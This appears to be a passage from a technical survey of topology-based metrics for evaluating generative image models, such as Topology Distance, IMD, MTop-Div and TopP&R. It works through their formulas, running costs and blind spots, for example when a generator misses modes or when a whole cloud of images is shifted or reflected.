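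Horak and colleagues describe their way of turning barcodes into vectors as ad hoc. They didn't use either of the two standard distances between barcodes, both of which match the bars of one barcode with those of the other as closely as possible. The *bottleneck distance* is the largest remaining mismatch, and the *Wasserstein distance* combines all the mismatches. They found the bottleneck distance too sensitive to outliers, and considered the Wasserstein distance more promising but computationally demanding. They say that neither performed satisfactorily in experiments, but give no figures. Ballester and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Charlier and others that used the bottleneck distance to compare generated with real data, though the data were credit-card transactions rather than images.

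Topology Distance is a Wasserstein distance between the two sets of H0 bars, with squared mismatches and the condition that every bar must have a partner, so it is less arbitrary than the words "ad hoc" suggest. Every H0 bar starts at 0, so matching bars only involves matching their lengths, and matching them in order of size gives the smallest sum of squared differences. The usual Wasserstein distance also allows a bar to remain unmatched, with a penalty that depends on its length. This lowers the total penalty when a generator lacks one very long bar, as in the example of the dropped square. Computing time is also not a problem for H0 bars, because sorting is fast.

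Horak and colleagues also argue that their score suits curved data better than FID does. If images lie on a curved surface, a long straight line between two of them may leave the surface, while a short one stays close to it, and the minimum spanning tree uses only the shortest links that connect the points. This argument seems weaker in practice, because with 500 images in 2,048 dimensions even the nearest neighbours may be far apart. Räisä and colleagues make a related conjecture that topological features could be one way to improve on existing fidelity and diversity scores. All the scores they tested rely on Euclidean distances and fail many basic checks.

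### Intrinsic Multi-scale Distance

Before settling on persistent homology, Horak and colleagues considered describing a shape by its spectrum, the frequencies at which it would vibrate if it were a drum. Different shapes rarely have the same spectrum. But estimating the spectrum from a sample requires a graph that joins nearby points, and they saw no good way to choose how close two points must be to be joined. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues had already based a score on the spectrum in *The Shape of Data* (2019), where they avoided choosing a distance by joining each point to its five nearest neighbours.

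IMD first builds this graph for each cloud, with an edge between two images if either is among the other's five nearest. It then forms the *normalised Laplacian*, a matrix that describes how the graph connects:

L = I − D^(−½) A D^(−½)

Here I is the identity matrix, A has a 1 for every joined pair and 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of neighbours of each image. The eigenvalues λᵢ of L are the graph's version of the drum's frequencies. They give the *heat trace*, a function of a time t:

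h(t) = Σ exp(−λᵢt)

The heat trace is named after the equation for how heat spreads, but it is easier to picture with random walks. If one walker starts at each image and moves along an edge to a random neighbour about once per unit of time, the heat trace h(t) is the expected number of walkers who are at their starting image at time t. At t = 0 it equals the number of images. At short times it depends on the connections around each image, and at long times on the layout of the whole graph. Eventually it approaches the number of disconnected pieces in the graph.

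The score is the largest weighted difference between the two heat traces:

IMD = max over t of exp(−2(t + 1/t)) × |h_real(t) − h_gen(t)|

The weight is greatest at t = 1 and negligible outside the range from 0.1 to 10, so the score is most sensitive to medium-sized structure. IMD is derived from the spectral Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a theoretical distance that compares how heat flows on two shapes at every time scale. It is a lower bound on that distance, so an IMD of zero doesn't prove that the two shapes are the same.

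IMD belongs to spectral geometry, not persistent homology, so it has no bars and doesn't count loops. Like Geometry Score and Topology Distance, it summarises each cloud separately, covers a range of scales and doesn't depend on where the cloud lies. Its closest link to persistent homology is that the heat trace approaches the number of clusters as t grows, and H0 bars also count clusters. But this limit hardly affects the score, because at t = 10 the weight is already less than a ten-millionth of its peak. Tsitsulin and colleagues also found that joining each point to its five nearest neighbours gave a connected graph at every sample size they tested, so the limit was always 1. Separate kinds of image affect IMD through the speed at which the heat trace falls. If only a few edges lead from one kind to another, walkers stay near their starting points for longer, and the trace falls more slowly.

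The graph records which images are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Doubling every distance therefore leaves IMD unchanged, but it doubles Topology Distance. Like the other two scores, IMD needs real and generated sets of equal size, because the heat trace is a sum over all the images.

Finding every eigenvalue of a matrix for 10,000 images would be slow, so Tsitsulin and colleagues estimate the heat trace. For each of 100 random vectors, they run 10 steps of the Lanczos algorithm, a standard method that works by repeated multiplication by L. These multiplications are fast because almost all the entries of L are zero. The known theoretical bound would require about 10,000 vectors for an error of roughly 0.01, but in their tests 100 vectors gave an error of 0.001.

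### Running cost

Tsitsulin and colleagues compared the running time of IMD with that of three other scores. For n images with d features each, FID takes time proportional to d³ + dn. The d³ comes from the matrix square root, which takes the same time for any number of images, so in their measurements FID's running time looked constant as n grew. KID takes time proportional to dn². Finding exact nearest neighbours for IMD also takes time proportional to dn², but an approximate search brings this close to linear in n, and the remaining steps are linear. With the approximate search, IMD's running time grew more slowly than KID's in the timing test.

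They report that the running time of Geometry Score grew exponentially with the number of images, so they left it out of their other experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, whose running time shouldn't keep growing exponentially. With 64 landmarks, the complex can't have more than 2,016 edges and 41,664 triangles, however many images there are, and the time to compute the distances is proportional to n. The reported growth may come from different settings or from the range of sample sizes they tested. With its default 10,000 repeats, Geometry Score is still by far the slowest of these scores.

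| | Summary of each cloud | How the score compares them | Main settings | Cost as the number of images n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geometry Score** | Average share of the scale range with each number of loops | Sum of squared differences | 64 landmarks, 10,000 repeats | Proportional to n for the distances, with a fixed limit on the size of the complex |
| **Topology Distance** | Sorted lifetimes of clusters | Euclidean distance | Ten groups of 500 images | Proportional to n² |
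| **IMD** | Heat trace | Largest weighted difference | 5 neighbours, 100 random vectors, 10 steps | Proportional to n², or nearly to n with approximate search |

### More recent scores

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a score closely related to Topology Distance. It draws a triangle over each finite bar of the barcode, with the bar as its base and a height of half the bar's length. A bar of length ℓ then has an area of ℓ²/4, and PLDiv is the total area:

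PLDiv = ¼ Σ ℓᵢ²

For H0 bars, PLDiv is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, or a quarter of the squared length of the longevity vector without its infinite entry. It therefore reduces the list used by Topology Distance to one number. Squaring gives most of the weight to the longest gaps. The two real squares have a PLDiv of 26.5. The generator that drops one square scores 0.75, but the generator that repeats one corner of each square scores 25, even though it produces only two different images.

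PLDiv measures the diversity of a single set and uses no reference data. To grade a generator, a user would have to compute it for the real images too and compare the two values. Noise that pushes images away from their neighbours also lengthens the links, so a higher value isn't necessarily better. Ba and colleagues say that PLDiv doesn't measure quality, and they prove that adding an exact copy of an image leaves the score unchanged.

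Most of their experiments use text, but one uses Colored MNIST, a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They kept the number of images at 750 and increased the number of digit classes from one to ten, repeating this for ten random orders of the classes. PLDiv had a higher correlation with the number of classes than the three other diversity scores they tried, both with Inception features and with ResNet-18 features. The images came from the dataset, not a generator, so the experiment doesn't show how well PLDiv detects the failures of real generators.

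Their shortcut for computing PLDiv would also let researchers compute Topology Distance on tens of thousands of images instead of 500. They join each image to its 20 nearest neighbours, rather than to every other image, and find the minimum spanning tree among those links. Using 10, 50 or 100 neighbours gave almost identical scores. On a server, the calculation with cosine distances took 2.7 seconds for 5,000 images and 68 seconds for 40,000. Researchers would still need sets of equal size, since PLDiv itself rose from 46.5 to 232.9 between 5,000 and 40,000 images.

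*Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of the scores that Ba and colleagues compared with PLDiv. The score uses *magnitude*, roughly the number of points that look distinct at zoom level t. The calculation fills a matrix with the similarities exp(−t × distance) for all pairs of points, inverts the matrix and adds up the entries of the inverse. For two points at distance s, the magnitude is 2/(1 + exp(−ts)), which rises from 1 when they are too close to tell apart to 2 when they are clearly separate. Magnitude is not persistent homology either, but like IMD it turns a cloud into a curve over many scales.

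MagDiff, the version that compares two sets, is the area between their curves. The area counts as positive where the first curve is higher and negative where the second is, so differences at small and large scales can cancel. Limbeck and colleagues tested it on Inception features of CIFAR-10 photographs by gradually replacing nine of the ten classes with more images of the remaining one. MagDiff showed the same decline in diversity whether the nine classes shrank together or disappeared one after another, while recall did not. They caution that MagDiff doesn't measure fidelity and recommend combining it with other scores. MagDiff is also slow to compute. In timings by Ba and colleagues, MagArea, a version for a single set, took about seven minutes for 10,000 images.

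Other researchers have used persistent homology to train generators rather than evaluate them. *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (2025) adds a penalty for differences in topology when training GANs on small images of faces and anime characters. The paper cites Geometry Score and MTop-Div as evidence that persistent homology can measure image quality, but it uses CMMD, the MMD on CLIP features, to choose which stage of training to report.

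## Scores that also compare where the two clouds lie

Unlike Geometry Score, Topology Distance and IMD, the scores below also use distances between real and generated images, so they can change when the whole generated cloud shifts. They measure fidelity and diversity separately.

### MTop-Div

Barannikov and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for two clouds to have the same number of loops at each scale, because the loops should also be in the same places. They put both clouds, P and Q, into one table of distances, and set every distance between two points of Q to zero:

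| | Points of P | Points of Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Points of P** | true distances | true distances |
| **Points of Q** | true distances | 0 |

They then build a Vietoris–Rips filtration from this table and call its barcode the *cross-barcode* of P and Q. MTop-Div, which some papers shorten to MTD, is the total length of the H1 bars:

MTop-Div(P, Q) = Σ (death − birth), over all H1 bars in the cross-barcode

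The zeros join all the points of Q at scale 0 and fill every loop and cavity among them, so Q becomes one solid blob. A point of P that lies on a point of Q joins the blob immediately, and a loop in P that follows a loop in Q also fills at once. Only the parts of P that lie away from Q can produce bars, and the farther away they are, the longer the bars can last. Topologically, this is equivalent to shrinking Q to a single point and seeing what structure remains. If nothing remains, adding P to Q has created no new clusters, loops or cavities and has filled none of the old ones.

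For example, suppose eleven real images of a face differ only in the angle of the head and lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, ..., 10. A generator produces only the two extreme angles, at positions 0 and 10. Let P be the real images and Q the generated ones. At scale 1, each real image is linked to the next, which forms a chain from one generated image to the other. The zero-length link between the two generated images closes this chain into a loop. At scale 5, the middle real image is linked to both generated images, and the triangle formed by these three images fills the loop. The cross-barcode therefore has one H1 bar, from 1 to 5, and MTop-Div is 4. If the generator produced all eleven angles, the score would be 0.

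This example also has nine H0 bars, one for each missing angle, but each has length 1, which is only the step from one angle to the next. The H1 bar gets longer as the missing stretch gets wider. This is a good reason to count loops, since generators may often cover part of a kind of image and miss the rest.

Loops are less suitable when a whole kind of image is missing. If the real data are the two unit squares with a gap of 10 between them, and the generator draws only the left-hand square, the right-hand square gives three H0 bars of length 1 and one of length 10 that ends when the square joins the blob. That long bar is a clear sign of a dropped mode, but MTop-Div ignores H0 bars. Its score of 0.46 comes from two H1 bars, one of length 0.41 from the loop inside the missing square and one of length 0.05 from a loop that forms when the square joins the blob. Widening the gap to 100 would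 lower the score slightly, to 0.42. MTop-Div therefore detects a distant missing mode mainly through the loops inside it, and the mode's distance from the generated images hardly affects the score.

Barannikov and colleagues mention other ways to summarise the cross-barcode, including the longest bar, the number of bars and the sum of their squared lengths. They suggest that different summaries may suit different cases, and note that the H0 and H1 bars are relatively fast to compute. The sum of H1 lengths also has a simple link to Geometry Score, since it equals the average number of loops over the range of scales multiplied by the length of that range. Each extra loop therefore raises MTop-Div, but it does not always raise Geometry Score.

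### What the Hausdorff bound guarantees

The *Hausdorff distance* between two clouds is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to its nearest point in the other. Barannikov and colleagues prove that no bar in the cross-barcode is longer than this distance, except the one H0 bar that never ends. If every real image is within 3 of a generated image, and vice versa, no finite bar can be longer than 3. Two identical clouds have an empty cross-barcode and a score of 0.

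The proof gives a tighter limit, the largest distance from a point of P to its nearest point of Q. In the head-angle example, the middle face is 5 away from the nearest generated image, and the H1 bar has length 4.

Because the limit applies to each bar separately, many short bars can still add up to a high score. A long bar means that some point of P is far from Q, but a score of 0 doesn't mean that P is close to Q. If P consists of one image repeated a thousand times, it forms no loops with Q and scores 0, however far away it lies.

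### Why the order of the clouds matters

Only points of P that are far from Q can produce bars, so swapping the clouds changes what the score measures. MTop-Div(D, M) takes the real images (D, for "data") as P and the generated images (M, for "model") as Q. It rises when real images have no generated image nearby, and is related to recall. MTop-Div(M, D) swaps the clouds, so it rises when generated images have no real image nearby, and is related to precision. Lower values are better for both versions, whereas higher precision and recall are better.

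When the generator leaves out the right-hand square, MTop-Div(D, M) is 0.46 and MTop-Div(M, D) is exactly 0, because every generated image coincides with a real one. If the generator reproduces both real squares and adds a third at a distance of 10, the two values swap. *CodeTD* (2026) applies the same construction to the attention weights of language models and similarly describes it as a measure of how well one set covers another.

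Barannikov and colleagues say users can report the two versions separately or average them. They used MTop-Div(D, M) for deliberately damaged photographs and MTop-Div(M, D) to rank trained image generators. A ranking based only on MTop-Div(M, D) does not directly penalize a generator for missing some kinds of image, so it matters which version a paper used.

### Settings and running time

By default, the algorithm averages the score over 100 random draws, each with 1,000 points for P and 10,000 for Q. In the experiments, 10 to 100 draws were generally enough. Most reported scores are averages over 20 draws, and those for MNIST use only 100 points for P and 1,000 for Q. Using more points for Q probably helps because a sparse sample of Q would have accidental gaps, and points of P in those gaps would look like real discrepancies.

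Setting the distances within Q to zero also saves computation. When P has 1,000 points and Q has 10,000, the algorithm skips about 50 million distances within Q. It computes only the 10 million between P and Q and the half million within P.

For images with 3.15 million coordinates, Barannikov and colleagues report that one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics processor takes 15 seconds to compute the distances and 30 seconds to compute the cross-barcode, so 20 draws take 15 minutes and 100 draws take 75 minutes. The time for the distances grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but the time for the barcode does not depend on that number. In the worst case, the barcode time grows with the cube of the number of simplices, but in practice most entries in the matrix are zero and the calculation is much faster. MTop-Div is therefore practical for large images, but slower than a feature distance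 once the features are available.

### Interpreting the score

MTop-Div has no fixed scale. Doubling every distance doubles the length of every bar, so storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies the score by 255. Barannikov and colleagues report scores ranging from less than 1 for points in the plane to more than 6,000 for MNIST digits. A score means little unless it is compared with another computed on the same data with the same settings.

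Even a perfect generator would usually score above 0, because two random samples from the same distribution don't coincide. Mironenko, Burnaev and Barannikov (2026), in *The density of cross-persistence diagrams and its applications*, measure this baseline by repeatedly computing MTop-Div between a reference cloud and random samples from it. This shows how much the score varies when there is no real difference. They then check whether an unknown sample's score fits the distribution of these scores. The method separated the MNIST digits well, but the score distributions overlapped noticeably for about 40% of the pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and COIL-20, a collection of photographs of 20 objects. Mironenko and colleagues also warn that cross-barcodes take a lot of computation, and this baseline requires many of them.

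### Normalized Topological Divergence

*Topological alternatives for Precision and Recall in generative models* (Dmitriev, Trofimov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Normalized Topological Divergence (NTD), which uses the same table of distances as MTop-Div. In the paper's notation, P is the generated cloud and Q is the real one, so the distances set to zero in the table are those between real images. NTD also works without an encoder, directly on pixels or, for audio, on spectrograms.

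One reason to normalise a topological score is to make it comparable between datasets. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) gives another, for a related score that compares how two neural networks represent the same data. That score also adds up bar lengths, and a few extremely long bars sometimes account for much of the total. These bars can come from a handful of unusual pairs of samples, so the total may not reflect the clouds as a whole. Dividing by a common scale would make scores easier to compare, but it wouldn't reduce the longest bars' share of the total.

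Dmitriev and colleagues say that NTD measures fidelity and diversity together and provides a trade-off between precision and recall. They tested it on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST, two sets of animal faces, recorded speech and artificial clusters, with ten families of generators. They report that it detects blur, mode collapse and excess variance, and shows differences in variance better than density and coverage or TopP&R, described below. Three of the four authors also worked on MTop-Div, so these comparisons are not independent.

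They also describe NTD as fully differentiable, so a training program can calculate how a small change to each generated image would change the score, and could use the score as a training objective. Its differentiability probably comes from the construction it shares with MTop-Div, because the start and end of each bar are distances between particular points, and these distances change smoothly as the points move.

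Both scores are computed on pixels, so they do not depend on any encoder's training, but they are probably sensitive to small shifts of a photograph, like the other pixel-based scores that Xu and colleagues tested. NTD could also be computed on features, since its construction needs only distances.

### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Precision and recall are strictly defined using the supports of the full distributions, so every practical version must first estimate those supports from samples.

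The most common estimate draws a ball around the features of each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. All the balls together form the estimated real support. The same procedure with the generated images gives the estimated generated support. For N real images xᵢ and M generated images yⱼ,

Precision = (number of yⱼ inside at least one real ball) / M

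Recall = (number of xᵢ inside at least one generated ball) / N

A common choice for k is 3. The balls adapt to the data, since they are larger where images are sparser. But this makes the estimate vulnerable to outliers, because an isolated image gets a very large ball. Suppose the real images have only one feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The third-nearest neighbour of the image at 20 is the one at 2, so its ball has a radius of 18 and reaches from 2 to 38. A generated image at 35 then counts as realistic, although it is 15 away from the nearest real image.

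Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticise precision and recall for this sensitivity to outliers, and also for failing to recognise when two distributions are identical. They propose *density* and *coverage* as replacements. Both use only the balls around real images:

Density = (total number of real balls that contain each yⱼ, added over all yⱼ) / (kM)

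Coverage = (number of real balls that contain at least one yⱼ) / N

Density counts how many balls contain each generated image and divides by k, while precision checks only whether at least one ball does. With k = 3, the generated image at 35 contributes 1/3 because only the outlier's ball contains it. A generated image at 2.5 lies inside all six balls and contributes 2. Density is the average of these contributions, so it can be greater than 1.

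Coverage draws balls only around real images because a generator may produce many outliers, and the huge balls around them would inflate recall. A single real outlier can raise coverage by at most 1/N, where N is the number of real images.

The expected scores for a perfect generator are also easy to calculate. If the two distributions are identical, a generated image lies inside k real balls on average, so the expected density is 1. For coverage, a real image's ball contains no generated image only if the image's k nearest neighbours in the combined cloud are all real. If the two sets are large and equal in size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so the probability of this is about 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, the usual setting, the expected coverage is about 97%.

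### TopP&R

*TopP&R* (Topological Precision and Recall) replaces the balls with an estimate of density and discards regions where the density is too low to distinguish from sampling noise. It first uses a random projection to reduce each image's features to 32 numbers, because estimating a density in thousands of dimensions would take far more images than the usual 10,000.

Next, it places a small smooth bump on every image and adds the bumps together. This is a *kernel density estimate*:

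p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here n is the number of images, d is 32, K is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. The same calculation on the generated images gives their density, q̂.

TopP&R sets the noise threshold c using the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method that draws new samples of n images from the original sample, allowing repeats. Each new sample gives a slightly different density estimate. The largest difference between the new and original estimates, over all locations, measures how far random sampling alone can shift the estimate. The threshold is chosen so that this difference rarely exceeds c, for example in only 10% of the new samples.

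This procedure always removes an isolated outlier at such a threshold. In a large set, a bootstrap sample leaves out any given image about 37% of the time. When it leaves out the outlier, the density at that location falls to zero, so the largest difference is at least the outlier's density. Since this happens in more than 10% of the samples, c can't be lower than that density. Two outliers at the same place are both absent about 14% of the time, so the procedure removes them for the same reason.

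TopP&R's connection with topology comes from bars that measure density instead of distance. As a density level falls from the estimate's highest peak to zero, a cluster appears when the level reaches a peak, and merges with another when the level is low enough to include a path between them. The length of a cluster's bar is the drop in level between these two events. A cluster with a peak lower than c must have a bar shorter than c, and random sampling could produce a bar of that length. TopP&R removes such clusters by keeping only the region where the density is above c. It therefore uses persistent homology to justify its threshold, but doesn't need to calculate or compare barcodes.

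With separate thresholds c_real and c_gen, the two scores are

TopP = (number of yⱼ with p̂(yⱼ) > c_real and q̂(yⱼ) > c_gen) / (number of yⱼ with q̂(yⱼ) > c_gen)

TopR = (number of xᵢ with q̂(xᵢ) > c_gen and p̂(xᵢ) > c_real) / (number of xᵢ with p̂(xᵢ) > c_real)

TopP is the share of generated images that lie in the real support, after removing generated outliers. TopR is the share of real images that lie in the generated support, after removing real outliers. If a generator produced a few isolated failures, ordinary precision would fall but TopP would not, because those images don't enter the calculation. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the user regards rare failures as noise or as a fault in the generator.

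The paper proves that TopP and TopR are *consistent*, meaning they approach the true precision and recall as the number of images grows. This holds even if some images are arbitrary outliers, as long as their share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a collection in which 5% of the images are always corrupt. The theorem also assumes distributions without tails, meaning their density doesn't fade gradually towards zero at the edges. Image features may well have tails, and then the position of the edge depends on the threshold.

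The theorem applies to the space in which TopP&R estimates the densities, and a projection to 32 dimensions loses information. A standard Gaussian random projection of this size typically changes the distance between two points by about 12%. 10,000 images form about 50 million pairs, and the distances within some pairs will change by half or more. Two clouds that are separate in the original features may overlap after the projection. Since the projection is random, researchers comparing generators should use the same one for all of them.

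MTop-Div usually starts from Euclidean distances between pixels, and TopP&R measures closeness in the projected features, although Räisä and colleagues cite both as examples of using topological features to move beyond Euclidean distances. If those distances don't reflect well how similar images are, the later topological steps can't fully correct the problem.

| | Diversity | Fidelity | Where it measures the images | Typical settings |
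|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MTop-Div** | Loops formed by real images away from generated ones | Loops formed by generated images away from real ones | Raw pixels | 1,000 and 10,000 points, 10 to 100 draws |
| **Precision and recall** | Share of real images inside generated balls | Share of generated images inside real balls | Encoder features | k = 3 |
| **Density and coverage** | Share of real balls that contain a generated image | Average number of real balls around a generated image, divided by k | Encoder features | k = 5 |
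| **TopP&R** | Share of retained real images in the generated support | Share of retained generated images in the real support | Encoder features projected to 32 dimensions | 10,000 images |

### Graded links and direct distances

*Assessing Image and Text Generation With Topological Analysis and Fuzzy Logic* (Mordido, 2021) presents the Fuzzy Topology Impact (FTI), which avoids a strict boundary between inside and outside the support. FTI builds one graph from the real images and another from the generated ones. The graphs are "fuzzy" in that a link between two images can have any strength from 0 to 1. FTI measures quality by the effect of generated images on the real graph, and diversity by the effect of real images on the generated graph.

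*Barcode Method for Generative Model Evaluation driven by Topological Data Analysis* (2021) calculates fidelity and diversity from the distances between real and generated images. The paper presents its "barcode" as inspired by topological data analysis, but it is not quite the barcode of persistent homology, so the results aren't direct evidence about scores that count clusters or loops.

In November 2026, *The Fault in Our Metrics* proposed an even simpler use of these distances, based on the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare two sets of points. To measure fidelity, it finds the nearest real neighbours of each generated image in Inception features and averages the distances. To measure diversity, it does the same from each real image to its nearest generated neighbours. The method doesn't estimate a support, so an outlier can't create an oversized ball. Because each image has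 its own distance, a user can also list the least realistic generated images, or the real images that the generator covers worst.

An average of nearest-neighbour distances doesn't show how the distant images are arranged. Suppose 100 real images are each 10 away from the nearest generated image. They contribute the same amount to the average whether the generator is missing one kind of image or five. The H0 bars of the cross-barcode can distinguish the two cases. There is one long bar if the images form a single tight cluster, and there are five if they form five well-separated clusters.

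## What the formulas imply about blind spots

A score cannot detect a failure that leaves every quantity in its formula unchanged, so we can predict some blind spots from the definitions above without experiments. These predictions are exact for infinitely many images but may hold only approximately for a finite sample.

### Half the modes missing from a circle

Suppose the real data form eight equally common modes, evenly spaced on a circle of radius r in feature space. A generator produces only every other mode around the circle, each equally often. Images vary within each mode in the same way in both sets.

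In both the generator's four modes and the missing four, every mode has another directly opposite, so the means are equal and the third-order averages, measured from the centre, are zero. The averages of squares also agree. The horizontal coordinate x, measured from the same point, is r, −r, 0 and 0 for the generator's modes, so x² averages r²/2. For the missing modes, x is r/√2 or −r/√2, so x² is always r²/2. FID and KID use only averages up to third order, so both are exactly zero even though half the modes are missing. Tsitsulin and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with two other distributions that share their first three moments.

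| | Eight real modes | Four generated modes |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of x²** | r²/2 | r²/2 |
| **Third-order averages** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of x⁴** | 3r⁴/8 | r⁴/2 |
| **Modes join and the loop appears** | 0.77r | 1.41r |
| **Loop fills** | 1.85r | 2r |

The table treats each mode as a single point. The barcodes differ because the generator's modes are farther apart. The loop around the circle appears when neighbouring modes join, and it fills when three mutually joined modes first form a triangle containing the centre. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) proves the general rule for evenly spaced points. With eight points, the smallest such triangle has sides spanning three, three and two steps around the circle, so the loop lasts until 1.85r, the distance between points three steps apart. With four points, every triangle includes a diameter, so the loop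 lasts until 2r.

FID's failure here depends on which modes are missing. If the generator instead dropped four neighbouring modes, the mean would move towards the remaining four and the FID would be about 0.62r² for very tight modes. An FID of exactly zero is also unlikely when there are only a few well-separated classes. If the centres of ten digit classes are in general position in 2,048 dimensions, any change in the classes' proportions moves the overall mean. This doesn't apply to the circle, because its eight modes all lie in a plane. Finer kinds of variation, such as poses or hairstyles, could be numerous enough for changes in their proportions to cancel in a similar way.

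A rare mode can be practically invisible to FID even without any cancellation. If one class in a thousand lies 10 standard deviations from the others on a single feature, dropping it adds only about 0.0025 to the FID through that feature. The class would probably differ on other features too, but even a total ten times as large would not exceed the variation in FID's bias that Chen and colleagues found between good generators at 50,000 images.

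The distribution of image features is fully determined by its moments, because pixel values are bounded and the encoder is continuous, which makes the features bounded too. Horak and colleagues' stronger objection to moments, that two different distributions can agree on moments of every order, is therefore true in general but not for images. FID and KID can still miss differences because they compare moments only up to the second and third order, respectively.

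An MMD with a Gaussian kernel is sensitive to moments of every order, so it can't be exactly zero on the circle when modes are missing, but it can still be very small. With a bandwidth of r and very tight modes, the squared MMD is about 0.002 when alternate modes are missing and 0.18 when four neighbouring ones are.

### What the topology-based scores make of the circle

Topology Distance clearly differs from zero when a small generated sample misses half the modes. Suppose there are eight real images, one per mode, and eight generated images, two in each of four modes. The real tree has seven links of length 0.77r, while the generated tree has four of length 0 and three of length 1.41r, so the distance between the two lists is about 1.9r. In a sample of 500 images, though, only seven of the 499 real links run between modes, so large variation within the modes could hide this difference.

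Geometry Score should also respond if it uses the complete barcodes. Over scales from 0 to 2r, there is one loop for 54% of the range in the real data and 29% in the generated data, which gives a score of about 0.12. The default algorithm is much less likely to find that loop. Nearly every image has closer landmarks in its own mode, so the algorithm joins landmarks in two different modes only if the slack α is roughly as large as the squared gap between the modes. On a circle of radius 1, the squared gap is 0.59, but the default maximum for α is about 0.016 for 5,000 images. If the modes are tight, the loop around the circle therefore never forms, and the score depends on small loops inside the modes.

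IMD should respond only weakly when a generator covers four of the eight modes in the real data. If each mode forms a separate piece of the neighbour graph, the real graph has eight pieces and the generated one has four, but the number of pieces hardly affects IMD.

More surprisingly, the default MTop-Div can be zero when half the modes are missing. With the eight real centres as P and the four generated ones as Q, the four covered centres join Q at scale 0, and each missing centre is 0.77r from the two generated centres on either side of it. At scale 0.77r, edges to both appear together. The edge between the two generated centres has been there since scale 0, so the triangle fills immediately. The cross-barcode therefore has four finite H0 bars of length 0.77r, one for each missing mode, but no H1 bars, which are the only bars the default score adds up.

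Barannikov and colleagues describe an H1 cycle as a path that leaves one point of Q, runs through points of P and returns to another point of Q. If the missing mode is a single point, the path is too short to leave a gap, but real modes have some width. Suppose each mode is a densely sampled disc of radius 0.1r. The side of a missing disc nearest one generated mode connects to that mode at the same scale as the opposite side connects to the other mode. This closes a loop, which lasts until some image in the disc is close enough to both modes. The loop lasts for only about 0.07r, while the H0 bar for the same missing disc has length 0.57r. Default MTop-Div should therefore respond only weakly to compact missing modes, so the H0 bars are a useful additional check when mode dropping is suspected.

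Ideal recall measures this example correctly. Half the real images lie outside the generated support, so recall is 0.5, while precision is 1.

### Moving or reflecting a whole cloud

Geometry Score, Topology Distance and IMD do not change when a whole cloud is shifted, rotated or reflected, because these moves preserve the distances within it. All three scores are therefore zero if the generated cloud is a moved copy of the real one. Because Geometry Score cannot detect shifts, Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest pairing it with a measure such as FID. Tsitsulin and colleagues designed IMD to have this invariance so that they could compare data from unrelated spaces, such as word vectors in different languages.

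Some drastic changes to images are rigid motions in pixel space. Turning every image upside down, or applying the same random shuffle to every image's pixels, leaves all the distances between images unchanged. Geometry Score on pixels would therefore be zero for a generator whose output looks like static, as long as one fixed shuffle could turn that output back into the real images. Photographic negatives would also score zero. Topology Distance would normally respond to these changes, because it uses encoder features and an encoder doesn't usually turn a shuffle of pixels into a rigid motion of features. It would still not detect a change that moved all the features together rigidly.

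Shifting the generated data by a vector v leaves their covariance unchanged and raises FID by exactly ‖v‖². MTop-Div also changes, but it levels off as the shift grows, as it did for the distant missing square. If the generated data are the corners of the real unit square moved 11 units to the right, the FID is 121 and MTop-Div is 0.46. Moving them 101 units raises the FID to 10,201 but lowers MTop-Div to 0.42.

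FID is sensitive to some reflections but not others. Reversing the sign of one feature turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8, which gave an FID of 1.6 in the earlier example. But reflecting a cloud through its own mean preserves the mean and covariance. Suppose 90% of the real images are in a mode at +3 and 10% in a mode at −3, both with variance 1, so the mean is 2.4. A generator that produces the reflected cloud has its common mode at 1.8 and its rare one at 7.8. It misses the real mode at −3 and adds a false one far from the real data, yet its FID is exactly zero. KID with one feature is about 967, because the reflection reverses the skewness.

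Barcodes also lose information other than a cloud's position. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (Oudot and Solomon, 2018) reviews when different shapes have identical barcodes. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) shows that near a typical cloud, the full barcode determines only the lengths of certain edges. Topology Distance keeps even less. For 500 images, it records 499 lengths, while there are 124,750 pairwise distances.

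In one hypothetical set, eleven images of a head turning in equal steps lie on a line, with neighbours at distance 1. In a second set, ten variants surround a central image, each at distance 1 from it along a different feature, forming a star. Both sets have minimum spanning trees with ten links of length 1, so the Topology Distance between them is zero. Neither set has loops, so a Geometry Score based on the complete barcodes would also be zero.

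Oudot and Solomon recount a stability theorem, which implies that if we can pair the images in two equal-sized clouds so that all corresponding distances agree to within ε, then the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is at most ε. A large bottleneck distance therefore proves that the two samples have different shapes, but a small one doesn't prove that their shapes are alike.

### The right modes in the wrong proportions

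A generator can cover every mode but produce some far too often. Its support is then correct, so ideal precision and recall are both 1, and any score that depended only on the topology of the support would be perfect. FID and KID usually change because the averages in their formulas depend on how often each mode occurs. In the earlier example with two equally common modes at −3 and +3, FID is 0.09 for a 55/45 split, 0.36 for 60/40 and 7.0 for 90/10. Small errors in the split raise FID only slightly because it grows roughly with the square of the error.

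The circle is again an exception, because the four compass points and the four modes between them have the same first three moments. Any mixture of the two groups has those moments too, so a generator could put 99% of its images in one group and still have an FID and KID of zero.

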